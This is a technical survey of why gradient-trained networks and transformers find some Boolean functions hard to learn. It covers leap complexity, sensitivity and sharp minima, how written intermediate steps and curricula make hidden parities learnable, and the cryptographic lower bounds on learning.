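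Each step also makes the next one easier. At typical starting weights, a product of k bits among d contributes a gradient of about d^(−(k−1)/2) to the weights on those bits. For d = 100, this is about 1 for x₁ but about 0.01 for x₁x₂x₃. Once the network gives position 1 a large weight, it has only one position left to find in x₁x₂, so the gradient from that product is no longer small. The same happens with x₁x₂x₃ once position 2 also has a large weight. Theorists call a target with this structure a staircase.

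*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) generalises this with a quantity called the leap. To find it, we write the target as a weighted sum of products and add the products one at a time, in the order that makes the leap smallest. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one product introduces. It is 1 for the staircase above and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ it is 4, because the last product introduces four new variables.

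"SGD Learning on Neural Networks: Leap Complexity and Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics" conjectures that the number of steps SGD needs to train an ordinary network depends on the target function's leap L, roughly the largest number of new input bits the network must pick up at once. With d input bits, SGD would need about d steps if L is 1 and about d^(L−1) steps if L is larger. The three-bit staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each term adds one bit, while the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the staircase would take 100 steps and the product 10,000. With four bits, the figures would be 100 and a million.

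One experiment on 100-bit inputs used the target x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄, whose terms introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new product. The formula from the same paper predicts on the order of 10⁸ training steps for this target and 10²⁶ for the 14-bit product alone.

The general claim, which allows exceptions for some special choices of coefficients, is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs, using a network with one hidden layer that is trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of its weights. For inputs made of bits, they proved that learners restricted to correlational queries need on the order of d^L queries. This matches the conjectured total computation for leaps of 2 or more, since each step of SGD computes a gradient with d entries.

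The leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant bits, and the theory assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows. Abbe and colleagues illustrate why this assumption matters with a target that has a separate term for every relevant bit, plus a parity of many of those bits. Its leap is 1, so the network can find all the relevant positions quickly, but it must still learn to compute a large parity on them, which may be hard.

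### Sensitivity and steep minima in transformers

Transformers have particular trouble computing large parities, even when they don't have to find which bits the parity includes. The usual explanation involves sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For 100-bit inputs, average sensitivity is 100 for the parity of all bits, 5 for a parity of five bits and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. For majority it is about 8, because a single flip changes the output only when the vote is nearly tied.

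Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty of learning functions such as parity to how a transformer combines positions. Attention computes weighted averages, so if it spreads its weight over n positions, one bit changes the result by only about 1/n. Parity depends on every bit, so the network must magnify these small differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector's deviations from its mean by their standard deviation. If the entries are almost equal, the divisor is close to zero and tiny differences become large. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer that computes parity needs large weights, strong magnification or both, and that this requirement grows with input length.

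A small random change to the weights usually removes strong magnification, because it moves the entries apart and the divisor is no longer close to zero. For a function with outputs ±1, Hahn and Rofin show that even arbitrarily small random changes to the weights alter the output on long enough inputs. The mean squared change is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, less a term that is tiny for wide models. For parity this bound is about 1, as large as the error of a model that always outputs 0, so weights that compute parity lie in steep, narrow minima of the loss. For majority the ratio shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the theorem does not guarantee a large change.

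Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with their theory. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness, or how much the output changes when Gaussian noise is added to the weights. For parity, sharpness grew with input length. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. In 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that didn't converge, so these results don't show how often training finds a solution.

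The same preference affects how transformers generalise. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs. On the remaining inputs, the models' answers formed a less sensitive function than the true one. When they trained new transformers on the complete table of either the true function or the one the models had produced, the less sensitive function also had the flatter minimum.

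Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the shape of the loss around a solution in the limit of very long inputs, not the path that training takes. It covers encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders have different limitations. Writing out intermediate steps removes the problem, because each step then depends on only a few tokens.

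### What transformers can express

A steep minimum makes training difficult, but it exists only if some setting of the weights computes the function. For parity, an earlier construction shows that two transformer layers are enough. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer computes parity for all input lengths. In a single layer, each attention head outputs ratios of linear functions of the bits, so a fixed set of polynomial inequalities determines the answer. A theorem by Kane limits the average sensitivity of such functions to about √n, up to logarithmic factors, which is too low for parity, whose average sensitivity is n.

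Earlier constructions for parity relied on unrealistic features, such as position vectors that depend on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove these features, but their construction needs four layers. It uses ordinary softmax attention, needs no layer normalisation and also works as a decoder. They set its weights by hand, so the result doesn't show that training could find them.

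### How rare the right weights are

Training starts from random weights, so the share of weight space that computes a function may also affect whether networks learn it. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study this share in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. In practice, layer normalisation adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. They prove that with this constant and bounded weights, the influence of any one bit approaches zero as inputs get longer. Such a transformer therefore cannot compute a non-constant function on arbitrarily long inputs with a fixed margin of confidence. This is compatible with the four-layer construction, which allows position vectors to grow with the position and requires no minimum margin.

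Their main theorem removes the constant, so the magnification has no limit. Even then, for almost every choice of weights, a transformer has some long inputs on which no single bit flip changes the answer. For parity, sparse parities and the function that returns the first bit, every input has a bit whose flip changes the answer. A transformer with random weights therefore has zero probability of computing any of these functions at every input length.

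Kövér and colleagues call such functions provably unlearnable for long enough inputs, but the theorem doesn't establish this, because training moves the weights away from their random start. They argue, mainly by analogy with Bayesian inference, that the starting distribution strongly constrains the result of training. In their experiments on 100-bit strings, every trained transformer learned the first-bit function perfectly.

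The theorem may not apply at that length. For a model with six layers and width 512, which is within the range they trained, it guarantees about n^37.6 insensitive inputs once n is large enough. That is more than the number of n-bit strings until n exceeds 300.

The same experiments suggest that average sensitivity isn't the whole explanation either. The transformers learned majority perfectly and failed on parity, as expected from Hahn and Rofin's theory. But results for sparse parities on 5 to 50 of the bits were similar to those for full parity, even though a five-bit parity has lower average sensitivity than majority. Leaps explain these results better. There are about 75 million ways to choose five positions from 100, and finding only some of the right positions doesn't improve predictions. Majority has a correlation of about 0.08 with each bit, so a learner can improve one bit at a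 time.

### From flat minima to generalisation

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, try to use flatness to bound a transformer's error on new inputs. They build a transformer by hand for targets that are weighted sums of a small number ω of parities, each on D bits, and show that its sharpness grows at most in proportion to ωD³. They then apply PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds this error for models that tolerate noise in their weights. The bound is tighter for sums of a few small parities than for sums of large ones.

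The guarantee applies to any model that fits the training data perfectly and whose weights are no larger, and minimum no sharper, than those of the hand-built model. The trained models that Lintilhac and Shaikh measured were about a hundred times better than the hand-built one on both criteria, but there is no proof that gradient descent finds such a model. For a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20 bits, a version of the bound that relies partly on measurement becomes informative at 8,192 examples. The fully proved version needs about two billion, far more than the roughly one million possible 20-bit inputs.

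### Which kind of function dominates in natural text?

Nobody knows how much of the predictable structure in natural text has small leaps or low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data has bounded sensitivity, but they don't measure whether text does. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent language tasks involve parity-like searches.

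Transformers learn some language-like tasks easily. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trains them on text from randomly generated grammars. In the simplest case, the model predicts the second token from the first, and learning time grows in proportion to the vocabulary size V. When the grammar is sparse, learning time grows as √V, so a vocabulary eight times larger takes about three times as long. Such pairwise statistics give a learner useful feedback from the start of training. Natural text contains many of them, but it also contains longer dependencies, which these experiments on token pairs don't test.

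Other tasks combine language-like input with high sensitivity to particular tokens. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses a graph-search task in which changing one token, the name of the target, changes the whole answer. But sensitivity to one known token is much easier to learn than a parity over many unknown ones, so such examples don't show that text contains hard parities. The paper also cites work by Vasudeva and others that extends the link between low sensitivity and flat minima beyond functions of bits.

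Log loss can't distinguish structure that a model failed to find from real randomness, so the success of language models doesn't settle which functions gradient-trained networks learn. If a text contained the labels of a large hidden parity, a model that hadn't found the parity would have a loss of one bit per label, the same as on a coin flip.

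## How do written intermediate steps make hard functions learnable?

Ordinary training can quickly find even a large hidden parity if the training text shows the steps that lead to each label. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought when a model writes them as tokens before its answer.

### Eight secret positions among a hundred

If the secret subset has 8 of 100 positions, there are about 1.9 × 10¹¹ possible subsets. About 50 labelled examples are enough to rule out all but the right one, so the only difficulty is searching for it.

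Training sequences can also include the intermediate steps. After the 100 input bits, four new tokens give the parity of the first two secret positions, the next two, and so on. Two more tokens combine those four in pairs, and a seventh combines these two to give the answer. With bits written as ±1, each of the seven tokens is the product of two earlier ones. A learner has 4,950 pairs to choose from for the first token and 5,565 for the last, or 36,785 for all seven together. This is about five million times fewer than the number of possible subsets of eight positions.

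Each step also has its own term in the log loss. Finding the right pair for one step lowers the loss by one bit per sequence, even if the model still guesses the other six. The model can learn the steps in any order because the text supplies the correct earlier tokens, so even the last step is a product of two visible tokens. By the earlier estimate for gradients, the typical signal is at most about 0.013 for a two-bit step and 0.000002 for the whole parity. For the signal to match the noise, a two-bit step needs several thousand examples and the whole parity needs about 2 × 10¹¹.

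### Proofs that the steps are enough

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that neural networks can learn some functions with such steps that they can't learn without them. Earlier theorems had shown only that training without the steps fails. They study parities on half of the n input bits, with the steps arranged in the same kind of tree. They use a wide, simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates an internal state. SGD trains only the weights that carry this state forward, and the others keep their random starting values. During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps instead of its own guesses, which is called teacher forcing.

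In their theorem, the number of examples and updates needed grows exponentially with the number of earlier tokens that a single step depends on. Each step in the tree depends on only two, so the examples and updates needed grow only polynomially with n. Without the tree, the answer depends on n/2 bits, and the guarantee becomes useless. At test time, the network has to build on its own steps, but its error rate on the answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of seven steps fails on 0.1% of inputs, the answer is wrong on at most 0.7%.

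The argument extends beyond parity to any function that a program can compute in polynomial time. Every such function has a polynomial-size circuit in which each gate reads a few earlier values, and the theorem applies if the training text lists every gate's output. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from inputs and answers alone, but a plain recurrent network can learn them from the gate values. The hardness result for parity is weaker because it covers gradient descent on full averages but not SGD.

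Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a standard language model of the time. On 32-bit inputs, it learned nothing in over two million training steps when given only the answers, but learned the task easily when the sequences included the tree.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that intermediate steps can make hard functions learnable even for a very simple network. In its model, each output position has its own linear predictor, which computes a weighted sum of the tokens so far for each possible next token and picks the one with the highest score. One such predictor is as limited as a perceptron. But picking a token is non-linear, and later predictors take the result as input, so a chain of them can compute anything that a circuit of threshold gates can. Each linear predictor is easy to learn from examples,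 so the whole chain is too. The theorem assumes that the training text contains every intermediate token and that some linear predictor reproduces each one without error.

Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a task requires its length complexity. The tree of Wies and colleagues has on the order of n tokens, but linear predictors need only on the order of log n. For example, they can write the number of ones at the secret positions in binary, starting with the highest digit. Suppose five of the eight secret bits are 1. Five is less than 8, so the first digit is 0. It is at least 4, so the second digit is 1, leaving a remainder of 1. The remainder is less than 2, so the third digit is 0, and the last digit is 1, which is the parity. Each digit depends only on whether a weighted sum of the input bits and the earlier digits reaches a threshold, so four tokens can replace the tree's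 seven.

Shortening the chain can also make each step harder. Malach proves that if each step may be a parity of up to k bits, about n/k steps are enough, but the work of finding a step through statistical queries grows exponentially with k. For eight secret positions among 100, the options include these:

| Largest step | Number of steps | Candidates for the largest step | Typical signal, at most |
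|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 7 | 5,565 | 0.013 |
| 4 bits | 3 | about 4.1 million | 0.0005 |
| 8 bits | 1 | about 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 0.000002 |

Malach trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention on multiplications of four-digit numbers with every step written out. It got exactly the right answer on 96.9% of new problems. GPT-4, a far larger model without this special training, scored 5.3% in 2023.

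### One gradient step

Kim and Suzuki proved a lower bound for training without intermediate steps and a positive result for transformers trained with them. Their model has one attention layer, which chooses earlier tokens by position only. A fixed function then maps the average of two ±1 bits to their product. If the bits differ, their average is 0 and the function returns −1; if they match, their average is 1 or −1 and it returns 1. Training only has to find which two tokens each step should attend to.

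Attention starts out spread evenly over all earlier tokens. The gradient contains averages, over the examples, of an intermediate step's correct value multiplied by two candidate tokens. This product is 1 on every example for the right pair of tokens and averages close to zero for any other pair. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than n² examples, a single large gradient update therefore moves attention to the right pair for every intermediate step at once.

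Kim and Suzuki prove a smaller gap than this contrast suggests. If the number of examples grows as n¹⁵, direct training needs at least about n gradient steps, while training on the tree needs one. The proven gap exceeds every polynomial only when the training set is exponentially large, because different parities are slightly correlated by chance on a smaller set. The lower bound also assumes that an adversary can choose the small errors in the gradients.

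Kim and Suzuki ran experiments with 100,000 examples of 64 bits. With 32 secret positions, a model that had to build on its own early guesses got better at the intermediate steps but never at the answer. Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier steps during training, solved the problem, as did a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones have become informative. Kim and Suzuki prove that a version with this filter and with weights rounded to whole numbers needs only log₂ k updates for k secret positions, which is five updates for 32 positions. The training loss in that version still compares every step with the correct one.

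Written steps also improve the guarantees for new inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh derive a bound on the error for parity, under the same flatness assumption as before. The bound grows linearly with the input length when the model writes out the steps and exponentially when it doesn't.

### Correct steps from several sources

All these theorems assume that a single procedure produced the steps. Real collections of worked solutions come from textbooks, forums and other models, which may reach the same answer in different ways. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, first released in April 2026, proves that this variety can make a problem hard again even if steps from a single procedure would make it easy.

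In its main construction, two sources always agree on the answer but write different steps. Learning from either source alone would be easy. The first source's steps are uninformative when the answer is 0, and the second's when it is 1. The training set always takes its steps from whichever source is uninformative for that answer, so the learner sees only steps it could have filled in from the answer. If certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, no efficient algorithm can learn from this training set to beat guessing by a fixed margin on new inputs, even though every step is correct and labeled with its source.

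This is a worst-case construction based on the decryption function of a cryptosystem, so it doesn't mean that mixed sources usually cause this problem. For noisy parities, the paper shows that the steps can reveal enough to learn the target without working out which source applies. When the choice of source doesn't depend on the input, selecting one source's solutions makes learning efficient again. A learner that can request small batches, each from a single source, can also succeed by combining the predictors it learns from those batches. The number of worked solutions it needs from each source doesn't grow as the target error shrinks.

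### From written steps to a single pass

A model may need intermediate steps during training but not afterward. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that first trains a transformer on complete solutions, then removes the steps one at a time until the model gives the answer immediately.

They prove that this works for hidden parity in a simplified one-layer transformer. The steps are running parities, so step t is the parity of the first t secret bits. In phase t, the text no longer contains the first t − 1 steps, so the model must predict step t directly from the input. By then it can compute step t − 1 from the input, so it has only one more position to find, much as in a staircase function. Each phase needs on the order of n³ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem relies on a fixed output function that distinguishes odd sums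 from even ones, and on rounding the weights to whole numbers after each phase.

The final network computes the parity of every input correctly in one pass. So a model that answers a hard question immediately may not have learned to do so from questions and answers alone.

The experiments used running totals modulo a fixed number, with 15 to 25 additions and 30 runs per setting. Models learned the task when trained with written steps but not when trained directly. After the steps were removed, many models still answered correctly on inputs like those in training, including some with only one layer. For a fixed number of weights, wider networks did better than deeper ones. This is indirect evidence that the models use some more parallel method instead of replaying the written steps layer by layer. On inputs whose totals followed a different distribution, models that no longer wrote out their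 steps exceeded 95% accuracy far less often than models that still did.

In another experiment, an ordinary feedforward network learned a parity of 12 among 25 bits with a tenth of the labels flipped. It received the running parities as extra inputs, which the researchers blanked out one by one during training. Training on a single mixture of all the stages also worked, but direct training without the extra inputs failed. A computer could check all 5.2 million subsets of this size, so the result concerns gradient training, not problems that are hard for every efficient algorithm.

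### Steps that nobody wrote

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents Abstract Token Curriculum, a method that uses no written steps. It feeds the model's last internal vector back to it as an additional token. The training loss covers only the final answer, so the model can use these vectors in any way that helps. The problems become harder in phases. For parity, only the first i input bits vary in phase i, and the model gets i of these vectors.

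Gatmiry and colleagues tested this on parities of 10 out of 20 bits, using a one-layer transformer and 20 random seeds. With both the schedule and the extra vectors, accuracy stayed nearly perfect through all 20 phases. With the schedule alone, it declined steadily as the parity grew, and without either, it stayed at chance.

The schedule reveals much about the secret. Each phase adds one varying bit, so the learner only has to determine whether that bit matters. Random inputs seldom isolate a bit this way, since the last ten bits all have their fixed values in only one input out of 1,024. Lower bounds for uniformly random inputs don't apply to a learner that gets chosen inputs.

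The theory behind the method is still highly idealised. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1/4, one large gradient step can concentrate 99% of the attention on the latest vector. They assume that this vector already encodes the previous phase's parity perfectly, and they train only one component of the attention layer.

They also tested a graph task in which the model receives two separate trees of 20 nodes with identical structure and must determine which of two nodes is connected to a given root. The full method reached 99.9% accuracy. Answering directly scored 48.3%, the schedule without vectors 49.0%, and the vectors without the schedule 47.8%, all close to chance. Replacing the early vectors with noise did not reduce accuracy if the researchers restored the last vector before the answer, but accuracy collapsed when they let the noise affect later vectors. The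 model was evidently using the vectors as intermediate results.

### When worked solutions are rare

Ordinary text mixes worked solutions with bare answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers on such a mixture to compute the parity of all the input bits. A fraction p of the sequences included the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, the model still did no better than chance when it always output its most probable token, even after training on about ten million sequences.

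Yet the model had learned to compute the parity. It couldn't predict the short answers, so it gave each value a probability of one half. Long solutions begin with the first input bit, which makes that bit the most probable first token. After it, the sequence continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and ends with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), so ending is more likely when p is below 1/3. In that case, a model that always picks the most probable token copies the first bit, stops, and is right half the time. If it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it writes a complete and correct solution a quarter of the time, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%.

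Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own outputs and favours the correct ones. In the simplest version, which keeps only correct outputs, each round doubles the odds of a long solution, because long solutions are always right and short ones are right only half the time. One round raises the share of long solutions from p = 0.25 to 0.4, which is above the threshold. Reaching the threshold from p = 0.01 takes six rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a tiny fraction of the original training, and the typical output grew from 1 token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the effect for a chain of linear predictors and a reward that checks every step, provided the share of long solutions isn't exponentially small.

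Reinforcement learning made a rare behaviour the usual one here, rather than discovering an algorithm, and it failed when that behaviour was missing. In one test on seven-digit multiplication, only a tenth of the training sequences included the intermediate steps, so the model never learned the long solutions and reinforcement learning couldn't help. The evidence was less clear for a pretrained Llama model with three billion parameters on school mathematics. It quickly caught up with a version trained entirely on worked solutions, then kept improving while producing solutions unlike those in its fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that these later gains came from its original pretraining.

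A model that has never seen complete solutions has to produce one by chance. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that picks each secret position at random from roughly n candidates. The model writes a correct chain for k positions with probability about n^−(k+1), where the extra factor accounts for stopping at the right point. Reinforcement learning on the full task therefore needs exponentially many samples in k. The number stays polynomial if training starts with short chains and lengthens them, or starts with most of the solution as a hint and shortens the hint, because each stage adds only a little to what the model has to find.

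### Hardness depends on the training text

These successes don't contradict the parity lower bounds, which apply when the learner sees only random inputs and their labels. We therefore can't say whether a next-token predictor can learn a certain function without specifying the training text. Depending on that text, the same network can learn the same parity on eight bits in one gradient step or fail to learn it.

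Someone also has to write the intermediate steps. If the first step is always the parity of positions 12 and 57, it reveals two of the secret positions, so only someone who already knew the secret could have written it. The universality theorems of Wies and colleagues and of Malach guarantee that suitable text could exist for every efficiently computable function, but not that anyone has written it. People have published a great deal of worked arithmetic, proofs and programs, but these mostly demonstrate procedures that somebody already knew. If nobody has written down how a function works, a model trained on this published text has only the function's inputs and answers to learn from.

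### Computation at training time and at run time

Lower bounds on gradient descent limit what training can put into the weights, not what a trained model can do with examples in its prompt. A model that can carry out Gaussian elimination will identify a hidden parity if its prompt contains enough labelled examples, even if that parity wasn't in its training data.

Gradient descent from an ordinary random start can't imitate elimination, but it can train a model to carry it out. The procedure is the same for every secret, and each operation involves only a few bits, so the theorem of Wies and colleagues covers it if the training text includes the intermediate steps. The weights then hold a general method, and the secret appears only at run time, in the tokens the model writes.

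With 100 bits, elimination would take a very long chain of thought, but a model that can run code could do it with a short program if the labels contain no errors. A developer could then use the recovered secret to write step-by-step training text, from which gradient descent could learn the parity. The model's weights would then contain a function that gradient descent could not have found from the labelled examples alone.

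## What do cryptographic lower bounds rule out?

The lower bounds on gradient descent assume limits on how a learner uses its examples, so they don't apply to a model that runs Gaussian elimination on examples in its prompt. Cryptographic lower bounds assume only a limit on the learner's running time, so they cover gradient descent on any architecture, Gaussian elimination in a chain of thought, and algorithms that nobody has invented yet. But nearly all of them depend on an unproved assumption that some cryptographic problem is hard.

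### From prediction to distinguishing

A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with its key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random function, which labels each input by coin flip. Like a hidden parity, a pseudorandom function is expressible, and it can normally be identified from slightly more examples than its key has bits.

Suppose that an efficient learner could train on examples of such a function and then predict the labels of new inputs with 51% accuracy. Imagine a box that contains either the pseudorandom function with a random key or a truly random function, and that returns the label of any input. The learner provides a test of which one it is:

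1. Choose many inputs at random and get their labels from the box.
2. Train the learner on some of these examples and keep 100,000 others back.
3. Let the trained model predict the labels of the examples kept back.
4. Answer "pseudorandom" if more than 50.5% of the predictions are right, and "random" otherwise.

If the function is truly random, the held-out labels are coin flips unrelated to the training examples. Accuracy then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, so it very rarely exceeds 50.5%. If the function is pseudorandom, accuracy averages 51% and very rarely falls below 50.5%. The test takes little more time than the learner, so an efficient learner would give an efficient test. Because the pseudorandom function is secure, no efficient test exists, and therefore no such learner exists either.

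Detecting a smaller advantage takes a larger test set. On the order of 1/γ² examples are enough to detect an accuracy of 1/2 + γ, so the argument rules out every advantage that shrinks only polynomially as the key gets longer. The argument also limits log loss, because no model can average less than one bit per label on coin flips. A model whose loss on new labels averaged noticeably less than one bit could therefore also be used to tell the two functions apart.

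A model can't get around these lower bounds by reasoning before it answers, because the tokens it writes count towards its running time. Pretraining doesn't help either if the key is chosen afterwards, since cryptographers usually assume security even against circuits whose designers had unlimited time to prepare before that choice. But the bounds don't cover training text that lists the intermediate values of the computation, because they assume that the learner sees only inputs and their labels.

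### From small circuits to finite automata

Hirahara and Nanashima (2022), in *Learning versus Pseudorandom Generators in Constant Parallel Time*, trace this line of work to Valiant, who observed in 1984 that secure cryptography makes the class of all polynomial-size circuits hard to learn. In the same year, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function from a pseudorandom generator, an efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient observer can distinguish from coin flips.

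The construction uses a generator whose output is twice as long as its seed, so each half of the output can serve as a new seed. The key is the first seed. Each bit of the input then selects which half becomes the next seed, and the first bit of the last seed is the label. Computing the label of a 100-bit input takes 100 steps, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths.

Later work showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert. Hirahara and Nanashima also describe work in the other direction by Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton, who built cryptographic tools from the assumption that some class of functions is hard to learn on average. Together, these results show that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn on average exactly when one-way functions exist. If every efficiently computable function were easy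 to invert, these lower bounds would no longer hold.

Polynomial-size circuits are a very broad class, so the hardness of learning them does not imply that simpler functions are hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant proved that some simpler classes are also hard in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989. They used the decryption function of RSA instead of a pseudorandom function. RSA is a public-key system, so anyone can encrypt messages they choose and use each pair of ciphertext and message as a labelled example of the decryption function. A learner that could use such examples to predict even one bit of new messages better than chance would break RSA.

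Ordinary RSA decryption is too complicated for a small formula or automaton, so Kearns and Valiant added certain powers of the ciphertext to the input. Anyone can compute these powers, and decryption then only has to multiply a secret selection of them. Repeating the input many times lets a finite automaton, which has little memory, go over it in several passes. As Bhattamishra and colleagues state the theorem, both inverting RSA and factoring certain products of two primes reduce to learning polynomial-size automata slightly better than chance. The learner may output any efficient rule, so the theorem covers learners that output neural networks as well as those that output automata.

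The inputs in this proof are far from uniformly random. In 1993, Michael Kharitonov proved that constant-depth circuits are hard to learn even on uniformly random inputs, under a stronger assumption about factoring.

### Noisy parities and learning with errors

Hidden parities can't serve as pseudorandom functions, because Gaussian elimination finds the secret subset of input bits. Random errors in the labels make elimination fail, and the resulting problem is called learning parity with noise (LPN). Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found an LPN algorithm whose running time is exponential in n/log n for n input bits, only slightly faster than trying every subset.

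*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns et al., 1994) applies LPN to learning probability distributions. Its hard example is essentially a next-token prediction task. A small random machine outputs n coin flips, tracking the parity of the bits at the secret positions, and then outputs that parity, flipped with a fixed probability such as 10%. The machine needs only two states per position, or about 200 for n = 100. With a 10% error rate, a predictor that has the secret positions built in averages a loss of 0.47 bits on the last symbol, compared with one bit for a predictor without them. If LPN is hard, no efficient training procedure can get noticeably below one bit, whatever the predictor's architecture.

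Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with whole numbers modulo some larger number q. *TAPAS* (2025) defines it as the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from samples, each pairing a known list with its noisy inner product with the secret. Suppose q = 17 and the secret is (3, 5). For the known list (4, 7), the inner product is 4×3 + 7×5 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. With an error of 1, the learner receives 14. Two samples without errors would usually be enough to find this secret, but small errors make the problem hard when the lists are long.

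LWE labels are noisy, while most learning theorems concern functions without noise. In a variant called learning with rounding, the label is the exact inner product, rounded. For instance, remainders from 0 to 8 could become 0 and those from 9 to 16 could become 1. Rounding hides part of the answer, as the errors in LWE do, but the same input always gets the same label. For some choices of q, learning with rounding is provably as hard as LWE.

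*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen et al., 2022) shows that if learning with rounding is hard, no efficient algorithm learns all polynomial-size ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels contain no noise. The networks in this theorem are the targets of learning. Under the same assumption, a small network can compute a function that no other network can efficiently learn from its inputs and outputs.

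*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi, bases its results on local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. An output bit could, for example, be the parity of three seed bits and the "and" of two others. Such a simple function of the seed would be easy to learn directly, so Daniely and Vardi keep the seed secret. The input specifies which seed positions to use, and the label is the corresponding output bit. Predicting new labels then means predicting further output of the generator. They proved hardness in this way for shallow ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs and for finite automata with uniformly random inputs.

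Hirahara and Nanashima proved, roughly, that collections of local generators that stretch their seeds by a polynomial amount exist exactly when certain small decision trees are hard to learn on average from a limited number of examples. The inputs contain only a few ones, and each branch of a tree depends on the parity of some subset of the bits.

### Automata with next-symbol labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues studied next-symbol labels, which show, for each prefix of a string, which symbols can follow it and whether it is itself a valid string. By padding strings with one extra bit, they showed that automata can be as hard to learn with these labels as without them.

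The construction starts with an automaton A that accepts only strings of N bits. It turns A into an automaton for strings of N + 1 bits, which accepts a string u followed by a bit b if A accepts u or b is 1. This adds at most N + 1 states.

For every prefix shorter than N bits, the new labels are the same: both 0 and 1 are allowed next, and the prefix isn't yet a complete string. This is because any such prefix can still be extended to an accepted string by making the last bit 1. After the N bits of u, 1 is always allowed, and 0 is allowed only if A accepts u. The only information in the new labels is therefore whether 0 is allowed after u, which is the same as the ordinary label of u.

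For example, suppose A accepts the three-bit strings with an odd number of ones across positions 1 and 3. It accepts 100, so both 1000 and 1001 are valid in the new language. It rejects 101, so 1011 is valid and 1010 isn't. The next-symbol labels for 1001 and 1011 differ only in the label right after the third bit.

Anyone with an ordinary example can therefore fill in all the next-symbol labels without knowing A. An efficient learner for the richer labels would then also learn automata from ordinary examples, which contradicts the theorem of Kearns and Valiant. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that adding labelled invalid strings doesn't help, and that the same padding works for Boolean formulas.

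Their theorem is about learning which symbols are allowed, whereas log loss measures how much probability a predictor gives to the symbol that actually comes next. Every string in the padded training set ends in 1, so a next-token predictor can reach zero loss on the last bit by always predicting 1, without computing whether 0 would also have been valid. Log loss depends on the hard function only if the text contains the function's value, for example as an ordinary label after each input. In that case, the theorem of Kearns and Valiant applies directly.

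### Wrong decryptions as hallucinations

Cryptographic hardness also limits the accuracy of what a model generates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate a model's rate of false statements to a simpler task, which is to classify statements as valid or not. Half of the statements to be classified are samples from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors. The model becomes a classifier if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

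error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true total probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small.

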